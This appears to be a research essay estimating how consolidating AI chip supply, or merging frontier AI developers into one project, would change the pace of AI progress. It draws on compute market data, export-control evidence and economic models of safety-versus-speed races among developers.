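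OpenAI has made less use of Google's chips. It signed a cloud contract with Google in 2025 but said that summer it was only testing the chips and had no plans to use them at scale. Its main alternative to Nvidia's chips is a chip of its own, which Broadcom began shipping in 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

Broadcom also helps Meta with its custom chips, so one company now helps design most of the serious alternatives to Nvidia. Because Broadcom sells no AI chips under its own name, it doesn't appear in the market shares. Under the 2*ab* rule, Nvidia could buy Broadcom without changing the index, and would then control the design partner of its main rivals.

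Ownership of the chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle rent out much of their compute.

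### Fewer chips at higher prices

In the earlier example, buyers took 100 units at a price of zero and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. If a chip costs $40 to make, competing sellers would push the price down to $40 and sell 60 chips. A monopolist would charge $70 and sell 30, so AI developers would get half as many.

That difference disappears if the factories can make only 25 chips. Competing sellers and a monopolist would both sell all 25 at $75, the highest price at which buyers would take them all. As long as factory capacity limits output, consolidating the designers changes who earns the profit but not how many chips are made.

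In 2026 the market looked much more like this second case. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimated that demand for AI models has been growing much faster than the computing capacity to serve it. The price of renting AI chips by the hour rose by about 30 percent early in the year.

TSMC and the memory makers build enough capacity to fill the orders they expect. A single designer that wanted to sell 30 chips would not ask for factories able to make 60. Consolidation among designers might therefore leave supply unchanged at first and reduce it several years later, when the factories that were never built would have opened.

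Combining the designer with the factory could have the opposite effect. In the same example, a monopoly factory selling to a separate monopoly designer would maximize its profit by charging $70 for a chip that costs it $40 to make. The designer would add its own margin and sell 15 chips at $85. One company owning both would sell 30 at $70, because it would add only one margin. Real contracts can avoid part of this problem by fixing quantities as well as prices. The combined company could also refuse to make rival designers' chips, which is foreclosure of the kind AT&T practised, so the extra output might not last.

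The price gap between Google's and Nvidia's chips gives a rough estimate of how much a monopolist could raise prices today. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on Google's sixth-generation chip in late 2025 bought about 2.5 times as much compute as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. The two prices are not quite comparable, since Google pays only its supplier's price while Nvidia's customers also pay for Nvidia's profit. A monopolist could try to collect that profit from every chip buyer.

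Google and Amazon chips provided about 27 percent of new compute, at roughly 40 percent of Nvidia's price per unit. If a single owner charged Nvidia's price for all new compute, what now costs about $84 would cost $100, so the same budget would buy about 16 percent less. The loss would be larger if the owner also raised Nvidia's own prices, and smaller if buyers found more money or factory capacity still limited supply.

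### Slower improvement

A chip monopolist might also improve its designs more slowly. But Nvidia's customers keep their chips for years, so Nvidia must improve on its past chips to sell replacements, as Intel did. That incentive depends on replacement sales, and in Goettler and Gordon's model, competition produces faster innovation than monopoly when a market grows fast enough. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old, and few owners were likely replacing worn-out chips.

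Many buyers of AI chips are short of electricity, so they still have a reason to want more efficient chips, which do more work with the same power. A seller that didn't improve its chips would also have to compete with rivals that improved theirs. Without Google, Amazon and the others, the seller would no longer face that competition.

Nvidia has so far kept improving its chips while supplying around two-thirds of the market. Its GB300 provides about 2.3 times as much compute per dollar as the H100, an improvement of nearly 30 percent a year. But Nvidia also faced competition from Google during this period. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says Google's newest chip is comparable to Nvidia's latest or better, although Broadcom earns money on each Google chip.

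A monopolist that slowed the improvement of its chips would reduce AI developers' compute gradually, whereas price rises would affect them within months. Suppose that spending on AI chips grows by 70 percent a year, as the largest buyers' capital spending has, and that compute per dollar grows by 30 percent a year. The compute bought then grows 2.2-fold a year. If the monopolist halved the rate of improvement to 15 percent, buyers would get 12 percent less compute than otherwise after one year, 31 percent less after three and 46 percent less after five.

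### What less compute does to the pace of AI

Nobody knows exactly how AI progress depends on compute. A common simplification is that the pace of progress is proportional to research compute raised to some power. With an exponent of 1, halving research compute would halve the pace. The real exponent is probably below 1, because developers would drop their least promising experiments first and because progress also needs researchers with ideas. With an exponent of 0.5, halving compute would multiply the pace by √0.5, or about 0.71, a cut of about 29 percent.

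The exponents in the table are assumptions. A value of 0.3 fits if good ideas are the main limit on progress, and 0.7 fits if experiments are.

| Loss of research compute | Pace falls by, if the exponent is 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5% | 8% | 11% |
| 50% | 19% | 29% | 38% |
| 75% | 34% | 50% | 62% |

The 16 percent loss from charging everyone Nvidia's price would therefore slow AI by 5 to 11 percent. A government that took over the chip supply and deliberately halved it would slow AI much more.

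Epoch AI estimates that total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means it doubles every seven months. If half of it disappeared today and growth then continued as before, the industry would regain today's level in seven months and reach every later level seven months late. The pace of progress at any given date would still be 29 percent lower than it would have been, but the total delay would never exceed about seven months.

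More recent growth has been slower. Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This counts only new chips, but the whole stock will eventually grow at the same rate if the trend holds. A one-time halving of compute would then delay its growth by nine months.

A permanent fall in the growth rate causes a delay that keeps growing. If the doubling time lengthened from seven months to nine, the industry would take three years to reach the level it would otherwise have reached in 28 months, a delay of eight months. After six years the delay would be 16 months. A small but lasting slowdown in chip improvement or factory building therefore eventually delays AI more than a large one-time cut.

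Developers can also choose which uses of compute to cut. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If it lost a quarter of the total, it could leave research untouched by roughly halving the compute that serves users, or protect its revenue by taking the whole loss out of research. A developer under pressure from rivals would probably do some of each, so the effect on research depends as much on how the developer divides the cut as on its size.

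### Most AI compute isn't at the frontier

A single owner of the chip supply would also decide where the chips go. At the end of 2025, the five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to uses such as choosing what people see on social media, running open-weight models, and doing research in biology and robotics.

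A later estimate suggests that five developers probably, though not certainly, had less than half of the AI computing capacity running in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, or about 6.1 million in total. If chips take three months to install, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running, and the five had 38 percent. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running and the five had 51 percent.

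With 16 million chips, an owner could halve the world's supply by taking almost everything from everyone else, and the frontier developers would still receive as many chips as before. It could also keep the supply constant and double the number of chips the five receive, which would speed up their progress by 41 percent under the square-root rule, or by 23 to 62 percent with the other exponents. Consolidating the chip supply would therefore slow frontier AI only if the owner wanted to hold it back. A company that sold to the highest bidder would speed it up, because frontier developers are among the most eager buyers.

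The market is already moving chips to the leading AI developers without a monopoly. SpaceXAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year that also covers part of a second site. OpenAI and Anthropic are growing their compute faster than the industry as a whole. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with a combined 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's supply triples. If that continued, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five.

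Once frontier developers have most of the chips, there are few left to redirect from other users, and their supply can grow only about as fast as the total. Epoch AI notes that sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require spending to more than double each year, from about $1 trillion. At that point, a chip monopolist's prices would matter far more to frontier progress than they do now. Until then, frontier developers can outbid other users for whatever the monopolist sells.

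### Export controls as a test

The closest real case of restricted supply is the US attempt to keep advanced chips from China. The United States began limiting sales in October 2022 and has tightened the limits several times. The limits target only Chinese developers.

The controls have been leaky. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in data centres abroad. Epoch AI's 5 percent figure excludes both smuggled and rented chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that by another count, about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China. Huawei has meanwhile overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper.

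In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export office, BIS, issued a rule on renting advanced chips. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the limits through data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule counts linked data centres as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's compute across several sites.

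The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also extends licensing to chip sales in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

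The rule is too new to have measurable effects, but the arithmetic above shows what to look for. If a hypothetical Chinese developer that releases a major model every six months rented half of its research compute and then lost all its rented chips, the gap between releases would grow to about eight and a half months under the square-root rule, and to between about seven and ten months under the other exponents.

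For the gap between releases to double to a year, the pace of progress would have to halve. The developer would have to lose 75 percent of its research compute if the exponent is 0.5, 90 percent if it is 0.3 and 63 percent if it is 0.7. It could lose that much only if it rented most of its research compute abroad. Unless outsiders knew the share it rented abroad, they could not use a longer gap to work out which exponent is right. A longer gap also might not mean slower progress, because a company that releases less often may put more into each release.

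The record since 2022 suggests that a shortage of compute delays followers less than a calculation based on compute alone implies. Chinese companies together owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, fewer than OpenAI alone used. A Chinese developer with an eighth of OpenAI's compute would be three doublings behind, which would mean a lag of 21 months if compute alone determined when developers reached each capability. Yet Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by only seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Smuggled and rented chips explain some of the difference. Chinese developers can also use others' published methods and train on the output of stronger models.

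Frontier developers have nobody ahead of them to copy, so a general compute shortage caused by consolidation would probably slow them more than export controls have slowed Chinese developers. The controls have also probably not reduced the number of chips in the world. When factory capacity limits production, Nvidia can sell the chips it is not allowed to ship to China to other customers, and most of its other large customers are American.

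## Races among AI developers, and what changes when there are fewer

Companies that build AI models face far more competition than those that supply their chips. The OECD's June 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that 47 developers were making language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over the same period, quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent. The number of developers offering the best performance for a given price rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and a model usually kept that position for only a few months.

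These figures are better evidence about price and spread than about frontier progress. A developer can be one of the eight by selling a middling model at the lowest price. Fewer developers could plausibly build the most capable model next, and almost all leading models come from the United States or China. The OECD warns that concentrated control of chips and cloud services could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

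A merger between two of the 47 would therefore matter little unless both were near the frontier. If they were, it could slow progress because they would no longer compete for each other's customers. Unlike ordinary patent races, AI races as economists model them carry a shared risk, because a developer that hurries may cause a disaster that also ruins its rivals.

### Trading safety for speed

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the model that most of this work starts from. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each developer in the model has a capability, meaning how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses how much of that speed to give up for safety. The fastest developer wins, and its level of safety determines the risk of disaster. "Enmity" measures how much developers would mind a rival winning safely.

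Suppose a developer values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 0.5, and a disaster at 0. The leader is 0.3 ahead in capability, and each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, meaning an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, its rival can win by choosing a level just under 0.5. Winning would be worth almost 0.5 to the rival, and letting the leader win would be worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so the rival cuts its precautions. The rival no longer gains by undercutting once the leader's safety level is 0.6 or lower. The leader therefore settles at 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent risk of disaster. If each developer placed no value on the other's win, the leader would have to go down to 0.3, and the risk would be 70 percent.

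Adding developers shrinks the leader's margin. If each developer's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the best two is one-third with two developers and one-sixth with five. At full enmity, the average risk rises from 67 percent with two developers to 83 percent with five.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each developer divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more developers share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Consolidation would therefore delay AGI and make disaster less likely.

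When there are more than a critical number of developers, they race even though the winner's expected payoff is negative. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, every company loses 200 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. The winner expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20. But a company that stays out while a rival races still bears the risk, and expects −80. If it joins, has an even chance of winning, and leaves the chance of disaster unchanged, it expects 0.5 × 60 − 80, or −50. Joining is better as long as it does not raise the chance of disaster above 52 percent.

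Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in this model, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical number. In an article from their university (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for safety as well as speed. That support would undo some of the slowdown from consolidation.

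In an earlier model, Polborn reached a different conclusion about the number of developers. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that several developers can succeed and compete for the prize, and that the least cautious of them sets the risk for all. Under these assumptions, risk is lowest with one developer and highest with two. Each developer beyond the second makes all of them a little more careful, because slightly loosening precautions is less likely to decide who wins.

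That result depends on how much winning is worth. In Polborn's formula, the incentive to be reckless is proportional to (*N* − 1)*w* / (*N*(*N* + *w*)), where *N* is the number of developers and *w* is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe. If the value of winning is half that loss, the expression equals 0.10 with two developers and 0.095 with three. If it is three times the loss, the expression equals 0.30 with two, 0.33 with three and 0.32 with four. In either case, going from three developers to two changes the incentive little, and going from two to one removes it.

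### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates, in months, how having fewer developers would affect the speed of AI progress. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the "takeoff" period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The starting numbers come mostly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the starting case, three developers each use half their compute for research to make models more capable, 5 percent for safety, and the rest to serve customers. They complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

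The danger grows as models become more capable, and rapid advances add to it. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts all later danger by nearly two-thirds. Delay allows more time for safety research to build up, but it also means dangerous models are in use for more months. In most of Gan's calculations, the benefit from safety research is larger, so a month's delay lowers the total danger.

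A developer accepts another month of delay if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*

*V* is the amount by which a month's delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole takeoff. For small amounts, a hazard of 1 percent means about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. *N* is the number of developers. The discount rate *r*, set at 0.25 percent a month, is how much of its reward's value a developer loses by getting it a month later. The contest sensitivity *k* measures how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 7.5 percent a month, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The prize *p* is the share of the industry's eventual value that goes to the winner.

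The formula follows from what one developer gains and loses by waiting. Its models are one of *N* sources of danger, so its delay lowers the industry's hazard by *V*/*N*. It loses *r* by waiting, plus *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N* because its rivals become more likely to win. Multiplying everything by *N* gives the condition.

Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times what each developer would keep anyway, so *p* is 3/(3 + *N*). With two developers, the hurdle is 2 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 1 × 0.6, or 5.0 percent a month. With three, it is 0.75 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or 8.3 percent. With four, it is 1.0 + 7.5 × 3 × 3/7, or 10.6 percent. Developers are less willing to wait when the hurdle is higher.

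Gan's benchmark is a common rule that sets the same research share for every developer while they remain separate companies. Because all of them slow together, none loses ground to a rival, and the rule takes account of the whole hazard. The condition then becomes *V* ≥ *r*, or 0.25 percent a month. Setting *N* to 1 gives the same condition, so a single owner of the whole industry would behave as if under the common rule.

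| Developers | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Five developers would also take 14.6 months, because four already spend everything on research except the 5 percent reserved for safety. Going from five developers to four therefore causes no delay, while going from four to three adds about three months and going from three to two adds almost ten. Replacing the last two rivals with a common rule adds 41 months.

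Large cuts in research cause proportionally much smaller delays because compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do. A developer that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18, since it reaches the later stages with more compute. At a research share of 0.06 percent, developers have almost stopped working on capability and are waiting for compute and safety knowledge to accumulate.

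### How much of this comes from the assumptions

Gan did not measure *k*, which sets how much a head start helps, but chose the value at which three developers would spend 50 percent of their compute on research. The 18 months are therefore an input to the model, not a finding. If a head start mattered half as much, three developers would take 29.4 months, and if it mattered twice as much, they would take 14.6. The model shows what fewer developers would do if they hurry because of rivalry, but it can't show that they do.

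The 75 percent chance of catastrophe is also an assumption, and it is high compared with surveys Gan cites, in which the median AI researcher put the risk from AI at 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, but Gan repeats the calculation at 25 percent. The common rule's research share rises to 0.72 percent, and its takeoff shortens from 69 months to about 48. Three racing developers still take 18 months because Gan resets *k* to keep that figure fixed. By the same arithmetic, two developers would take about 27 months, almost the same as before.

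The prize matters less at this lower risk. Removing it would close 69 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule, compared with 91 percent in the main case. If Gan first makes each developer count all the danger its own research adds, removing the prize closes only 20 percent of the gap. Below a risk of about 12 percent, the prize no longer explains the race. Three developers would then use more than half their compute on research even if arriving first won them nothing, because the loss from waiting would outweigh the danger it avoids. A common rule would still slow them, but by less. Scaling Gan's numbers down to a 10 percent risk gives a takeoff of roughly 34 months.

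Gan also assumes that the industry's total danger stays the same however many developers share it, so each of two developers is responsible for half and each of four for a quarter. This is why adding rivals makes each developer less careful. But a model may be just as dangerous however many rivals its maker has. When Gan instead fixes the danger from each developer, the prize's part of the hurdle follows the same curve as Polborn's formula. The hurdle is then 7.5 percent with two developers, 8.3 with three and 8.0 with four. Two developers would take about 20 months instead of 27.7, and a single one about 55. On this assumption, a merger from three to two barely changes the pace, and nearly all the slowdown comes from removing the last rival.

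The change from three developers to two in Gan's model is also closer to an exit than a merger, because the third developer's chips are removed and the other two keep only the compute they had. If two of the three merged instead, they would pool their chips. If the new company kept the 11 percent research share, it would have twice the research compute and finish in about 23 months.

Other omissions could change the results in either direction. Developers in the model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff. Real developers earn money from better AI systems straight away, which gives them a reason to hurry, but serving customers also uses chips that could go to research. In the model, compute also keeps growing even if developers nearly stop improving their systems, although investors might then stop paying for more of it. Fewer developers might also buy fewer chips in total, which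 would make the slowdown larger.

Gan includes no foreign developers. If one foreign company stays in the race, merging all domestic developers leaves two competitors instead of one, and the hurdle falls only to 5.0 percent, not to 0.25 percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the United States and China are already cutting safety work for fear that the other will get ahead. Part of its evidence is that major AI companies have closed safety teams, but competition with domestic rivals could also explain those closures.

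The single owner in the model is careful because it would lose the whole industry's value in a catastrophe. It ignores harm to anyone else, and a company can't lose more than it is worth. So the speed it prefers would be far slower than in a race, but could still be much too fast for the public.

### Slowing down without a merger

If only one of Gan's three developers cut its research to the common rule's 0.06 percent, the other two would slow only from 50 to 35 percent. They would finish in about 20 months, so the frontier would arrive two months late, compared with 51 months late if the rule bound all three. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction from binding all three.

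Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can credibly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, the response to one developer's small slowdown depends on the number of developers. With two, the rival always slows as well. With three, the others slow only if the prize is more than three times what each would keep anyway, and with four it must be more than eight times. Consolidation could therefore make voluntary restraint more effective even if it did not slow anyone directly.

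If every developer had to publish each finding about capabilities immediately, there would be no race, because all of them would work from the same frontier and nobody could get ahead. The prize would no longer reward speed. With *N* developers, one company's research would speed up everyone's progress by 1/*N* of what the whole industry's would, and would add 1/*N* of the danger. Each company would then face the same tradeoff between progress and danger as under a common rule, and Gan finds that they would slow to the same pace. Low appropriability, which usually counts against an industry's progress, would here slow development to a safer pace.

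Open-weight models as developers release them today would probably not have this effect. A company can keep its methods private, publish a model months after building it, and still profit from its lead. Open releases also lower the cost of entry, as the OECD notes, so they may add competitors. Gan also leaves out what foreign rivals would learn from publication.

In Gan's model, developers choose a research share once and never change it, so none can punish a rival that speeds up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines when two profit-seeking companies that can punish each other would slow development for safety without government involvement. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support.

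In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the companies can develop faster than that. Development is safe while the more advanced company stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Suppose safety advances at half the companies' top speed. A year of development at top speed raises a company's own profit by about 30 percent and lowers its rival's by about 20 percent.

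If both companies race, they advance half a year's work further each year than if both keep pace with safety. That adds about 0.5 × (30 − 20), or 5 percentage points, to each one's yearly profit growth. If racing carries less than a 5 percent yearly risk of disaster, both prefer to race, and no promise to slow down will last. A company that slows alone gives up about 0.5 × 30, or 15 points. Above a 15 percent yearly risk, slowing is worthwhile even if the rival keeps racing, so a permanent race is no longer stable. Between 5 and 15 percent, either outcome can last. Each company will slow if it expects the other to slow too and to resume racing after any cheating, but will race if it expects a race.

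Two rivals can therefore move as cautiously as a single owner would if they believe the danger to their own profits is high enough. Companies that see little danger to their profits will race no matter how worried everyone else is. Faster safety research makes cooperation easier, although Fudenberg and Koh find that it never rules out a race completely.

Companies also have to be able to see each other's progress. AI developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a company could break an agreement for months before its rival noticed. In the example, if rivals first see a model when it is released, a year after it is built, a cheating company can build up a lead of half a year's work before anyone responds. In the middle range of risk, cooperation lasts only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening it by letting outside evaluators monitor internal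 models.

They do not model three or more companies, so their results can't show directly how much easier cooperation becomes after a merger. Cooperation is probably easier when each company has only one rival to watch. It also depends on the companies staying separate, because each company's ability to race deters the other from racing.

### How people behave in a simulated race

These models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed what people do. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival technology companies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate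 payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won a prize.

Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback that would wipe out their earnings if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and a player who chose unsafe development in half the rounds faced half the maximum. Fernández Domingos and Han's results did not support their predictions, made before collecting data, that players would be safer when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

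The clearest other pattern was that players copied each other. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also chose it more often, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. A simpler version of the analysis found a slight effect in the opposite direction.

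The copying fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where each side's caution depends on what it expects from the other. But the players risked only their own earnings, whereas in the models of AI races one developer's mistake ruins everyone. Each player also had only one opponent, so the experiment doesn't show whether people race harder against three rivals than against one.

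## Merging AI developers into one project, and the rivals outside it

In the racing models, most of the slowdown from consolidation comes from removing the last rival. A government could try to remove that rival by merging its country's frontier developers into one project. Some advocates of such a project want to reach AGI sooner, and others want to bring its development under control.

### Who wants a single project

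Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *The Project* (Situational Awareness, 2024) that the US government would take charge as AGI approached, that the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge and that Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. He argued that a start-up could not protect itself against the espionage it would face. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI first. The commission did not say how money should be invested, Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

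*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a slower route. The US government, its allies and the leading Western companies would jointly buy the next generation of AI chips, build a cluster and train one frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, they would build bigger clusters, and only then bring in the remaining private and national projects, partly by selling the best chips first, or even exclusively, to the partnership. Belfield thinks this would be safer than leaving development to companies or to one government, but ranks it as the least feasible of the three. Belfield also thinks full nationalisation is very unlikely, because buying the companies would cost trillions and seizing them would provoke long legal fights.

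Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants nationalisation to take a dangerous technology away from a few very rich owners. Deutscher (2026) reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that the government might buy stakes in these companies. Buying stakes alone would leave the companies competing with one another.

Opponents include Adam Thierer, who argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major information technology prompts calls for central control. An article in Lawfare objects that the United States needs to lead in many uses of AI, not just one. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson call the overall effect very unclear in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025), but their best guess is that one project would do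 more harm than good, mostly because it would concentrate power.

According to Forethought, pooled compute would speed up American AI development, while more bureaucracy, less innovation and Chinese attempts at obstruction, such as a blockade of Taiwan, would slow it. The article does not estimate the net effect.

### What pooling compute would do

Suppose three developers have equal amounts of compute and each spends half of it on research. If they merge and keep that share, the project has three times the research compute that each company had. Under the square-root rule, its research runs √3, or about 1.73, times as fast. To go no faster than one of the old companies, the project would have to cut its research share from 50 percent to about 17 percent. It would then use as much research compute as one company did, so this threshold is the same whatever the exponent.

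This calculation assumes that the three companies had learned nothing from each other. In practice they read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and study each other's products. If half the value of each rival's research reached a company anyway, each company progressed as if it had two units of research compute instead of one, and merging raises that only to three. The speed-up falls to √1.5, or 1.22, and the merged project progresses more slowly than before if it cuts its research share below two-thirds of the old level.

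*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses actual chip sales to estimate that consolidation would give the largest American project four to five times as much compute, which would bring forward the growth in training runs by about a year. Putting nearly all the chips into one run could bring it forward by about two years, allowing a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027. That run would need the equivalent of 27 million H100s and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average.

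The project's annual cost, as a share of the economy, would be similar to the Apollo programme's at its peak. But Berg and Ho found that American companies were already on course to spend about that much on Nvidia's chips, so most of the acceleration would come from pooling rather than new money. They also warn that engineers need time for trial runs at each new scale, and that extra chips do not shorten this time.

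If compute doubles every seven months, tripling it once by pooling moves the merged project about 11 months ahead on the growth curve. The project would reach each later level of capability at most about 11 months sooner than one of the old companies would have.

### What a single project would lose

The merged project could also waste its advantage. The table shows how much pooling would speed up research for three equal developers and, in brackets, how far research productivity would have to fall to cancel the gain.

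| Before the merger | Exponent 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers learned nothing from each other | 1.39 times (28%) | 1.73 times (42%) | 2.16 times (54%) |
| Half of each rival's research spilled over | 1.13 times (11%) | 1.22 times (18%) | 1.33 times (25%) |

A loss of 11 to 25 percent is easy to imagine. One source would be the loss of variety, which matters most when separate attempts rely on different ideas, as in drug research. In 2017 Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had more money and computing infrastructure than any start-up. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it, as Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. The rapid rise of language models surprised both of Google's AI laboratories, according to Korinek and Vipra (2024) in *Concentrating Intelligence*. A government that had merged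 American AI research in 2018 would probably have put people from those laboratories in charge.

Managers would also lose their best means of judging their own progress. Intel could at least measure its delay against TSMC. Korinek and Vipra observe that OpenAI repeatedly released updates soon after a competitor took the top place in a public ranking. OpenAI may only have been holding back finished work until it needed it, but a sole developer would have no competitor to prompt a release.

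Government projects bring their own delays. Belfield compares the proposed partnership to the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with its allies and which ran notoriously late and over budget. Protecting a project from foreign spies would slow it further. Staff might need security clearances and permission to travel, and might work in windowless rooms without their own phones or ordinary messaging software. Belfield expects such rules to severely hurt hiring, retention and the speed of research. Researchers at an AI company can easily find other jobs, and the drug industry lost many of its inventors after much milder disruptions.

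The one merger of leading AI laboratories available to study is Google's 2023 combination of Google Brain and DeepMind. About a year and a half later, Google's Gemini model ranked second in the world, so a merger need not stall a laboratory. But the two laboratories already had the same owner and were trying to catch up with OpenAI, so the case is weak evidence about a project with no competitor ahead of it.

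In the online discussion of Forethought's analysis, one commenter argued that centralisation would massively slow progress in capabilities, and that the analysis had missed this, the most important effect. A defender of this view dismissed the Manhattan Project as a counterexample, because almost nobody in the West was working on a bomb before it began. The defender suggested nuclear fusion as a better comparison, because many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s and progress became very slow after the field centralised. Another participant replied that fusion had been waiting for better magnets, materials and electronics, and that the difficulty probably caused the centralisation. The response was that advocates of one large reactor design had won most of the funding for half a century, so nobody found out whether a better design existed.

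Nobody can settle the fusion case, because the better design is hypothetical. The breakups of IG Farben and the Bell System are stronger evidence for the commenter's view, because other firms patented more after both. But AI developers are short of compute, which merging could triple, and neither company's laboratories had a comparable shortage. The commenter is probably right about the direction of the effect over many years, when new ideas matter most, but may be wrong about the first year or two.

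### Speeding up or slowing down

The project's purpose would affect its speed more than any of these losses. If the three-company project kept spending 50 percent of its compute on research, it would run at up to 1.73 times the old pace. If it cut that share to 5 percent, it would have 30 percent of one company's old research compute and run at 55 percent of the old pace.

The commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI wanted a programme for "racing to and acquiring" it. Such a project would have no reason to cut research. The single owner in Gan's model would cut research almost to nothing, but the model doesn't include the foreign competitor that a government project would face from the start.

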